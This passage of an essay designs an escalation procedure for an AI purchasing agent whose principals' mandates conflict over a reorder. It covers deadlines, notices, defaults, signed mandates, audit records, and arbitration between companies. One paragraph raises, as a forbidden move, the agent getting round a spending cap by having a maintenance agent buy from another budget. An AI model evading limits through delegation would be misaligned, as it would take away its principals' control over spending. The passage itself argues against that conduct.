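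The condition is hard to meet with a purchasing agent. If the operations manager bought most of the parts herself, from a limited budget, her orders would show how badly she needed them. If the agent does all the buying, she can only state her needs, and she loses nothing by overstating them. The result is mathematical and doesn't show how real managers would behave, but it suggests that a company learns less from its managers' reports as it hands more of the work to the agent.

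### Arbitrators and courts

An outside arbitrator has no stake in the factory's parts, must hear both sides and usually gives reasons. A court can also force a party to comply, and a higher court can correct its mistakes. When people who don't trust each other are in conflict over a large sum, an arbitrator or court protects them more than any other option in the table.

These strengths rarely matter inside one company. Both managers act for the same company, which can't sue itself over the size of an order, and a judge would generally leave the matter to its management. An arbitrator would also need days to learn what the managers already know. Courts and arbitrators become important when the principals have no common superior.

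### An escalation for the third reorder

For the third reorder, the company should let the two managers try to agree first, then refer the decision to the chief executive, with a default if nobody decides. To work, the procedure needs deadlines and named people. Suppose stock falls below 100 at 10:00 on Wednesday.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 10:00 | The proxy holds the order for 150 units and sends both managers the same notice |
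| Until 14:00 | The managers can settle the conflict themselves |
| Wednesday 14:00 | If they haven't, the chief executive receives the notice and their replies |
| Thursday 09:00 | If nobody has decided, the agent orders 100 units |
| Thursday 10:00 | The deadline for ordering 150 units passes, and the monitor records a breach |
| By Thursday 11:00 | The agent tells the operations manager and explains why, as her mandate requires |

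The notice goes only to the people whose rules are in the smallest conflicting set. The compliance officer isn't one of them, so she doesn't get it. Each recipient needs a deputy, because otherwise the procedure fails whenever one of them is on holiday.

The notice should quote the two conflicting clauses, with their dates and signatures, and give the current stock, the amount spent so far and an estimate of when the parts will run out. It should then set out the options:

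| Option | Total for May | Still missing | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 units now | €22,500 | Nothing | Finance director |
| 100 units now, 50 in June | €20,000 | 50 units until June | Operations manager |
| Wait until June | €15,000 | 150 units until June | Operations manager |

The chief executive can give either consent. Ordinary code should fill in the clauses and the figures, so that a language model can't slant them, and both managers should see the same text. The notice must also mention that the second option would use up the budget and block any order for bearings until June.

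While the managers decide, the agent holds the disputed order and sets aside the remaining €5,000, because an order for bearings at 11:00 would remove one of their options. It can ask S for a delivery date if a grant covers such requests. It mustn't try to get round the cap, for example by asking the maintenance agent to buy 50 units from another budget. Thezvi reports that the October edition of the Model Spec adds a warning that the model shouldn't get round prohibitions through delegation or indirect action.

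A decision should take the form of a signed mandate. The director could sign a grant for one €7,500 order to S, expiring on Thursday at 10:00, and an exception to the cap for that order alone. The chief executive's decision needs the same form, and the company must first give the chief executive the power to amend the managers' mandates. Otherwise the decision will only count as advice, and the proxy will keep holding the order. In McGuinness's design, a mandate can be changed only by the principal who granted it or by explicitly authorised administrators, so the chief executive would have to be one of those administrators. McGuinness also suggests requiring a second person's approval for high-value mandates.

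Silence must never count as permission to break a prohibition, because the operations manager would then gain by raising the conflict while the director is away. The default of 100 units breaks no prohibition, but it favors the director by giving them everything the cap was meant to protect, which leaves them less reason to answer. The chief executive, not either manager, should therefore approve the default in advance. The record should also show who failed to reply. If the proxy can't reach the store of mandates on Thursday morning, it shouldn't send even the default order. McGuinness's design halts execution when the mandate service is unavailable, and a person would then have to place the order.

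The record should let somebody who wasn't there reconstruct what happened. Ferreira wants it to include the authority, the evidence and the outcome, along with decisions not to act. It should therefore cover the hours when the agent held the order. When a principal withdraws a mandate, McGuinness would record who withdrew it, when and why, which delegated mandates ended with it, and which actions the system stopped midway. For the third reorder, the company should add the text of the notice, the time each manager opened it, their replies, and the reasons for the decision.

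Such a record also partly answers Ferreira's question about auditing. If the operations manager has lost nine of the last ten conflicts, or the chief executive has approved the same exception three months running, somebody should change the mandates. But Ferreira warns that the record is sensitive. It would show the chief executive which manager opens messages at midnight, for instance, so the company should limit who can read the record and how long it keeps the details.

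### When the principals work for different companies

Suppose instead that the finance director works for a lender that pays for the parts, the operations manager works for the factory, and the compliance officer works for a customer that approves the factory's suppliers. The mandates and the numbers stay the same, but at 14:00 on Wednesday there is nobody to escalate to, because the factory's chief executive can't order the lender to raise its cap.

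The companies may now be coprincipals under section 3.16, and their interests conflict on some questions. The agent's operator has to tell each company that the agent also works for the others, and disclose facts that would reasonably affect that company's judgment. But the lender may not want the factory to know how much credit is left. Section 8.06 lets a principal state in advance that it doesn't wish to know certain facts, so the companies should agree on what these disclosures leave out. As a technical aid, McGuinness suggests that a mandate contain only a reference to sensitive details, while the issuing company keeps the full record.

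The choice of operator now matters more. If the factory deploys the agent, the factory's instructions go into the developer message, while the lender and the customer may be ordinary users. The model would then rank the factory above its partners because of where its instructions appear, even though no contract gives it that rank. To avoid this, the companies could have a neutral firm run the agent, or enforce each company's limits in a proxy that all three can inspect.

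An arbitrator can decide in place of the chief executive, but only if the companies agree to one, preferably in a contract they sign before any dispute. Courts in most countries will then enforce the award under the New York Convention of 1958. Arbitration can settle who pays for a stopped production line, but it will usually be too slow to prevent the stop. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, an emergency arbitrator normally has up to 15 days after receiving the file to issue an order, and the reorder has to go out within 24 hours. For urgent cases, the contract could name an engineer or an accountant to decide claims up to a fixed sum within a few hours, and leave larger claims to the arbitrator.

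The companies also have to decide how easily one of them can leave. With separate mandates, the lender can withdraw at noon and stop all payments, which gives it great bargaining power. If all three sign a single mandate for a common purpose under Italian law, the lender needs either just cause or the others' agreement to withdraw. That protects the factory from a sudden stop, but it can also bind the lender to an agent it no longer trusts. Software may not carry out either arrangement reliably yet. McGuinness notes that companies can already check one another's signed mandates without sharing a system, but that revocation across company boundaries is still an open problem, so the factory's agent might not learn of a noon withdrawal before it places an order at one.

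Because the principals have no superior and an arbitrator would arrive too late, the default will settle most urgent conflicts. An order for 100 units on Thursday morning still works, because it stays within the lender's cap and S has passed the customer's audit. It would not have worked in late March, when any order for the part would have broken somebody's prohibition. For that case, the contract would have to specify who bears the cost of a stopped line, or the customer would have to commit to finishing its audit by a fixed date.
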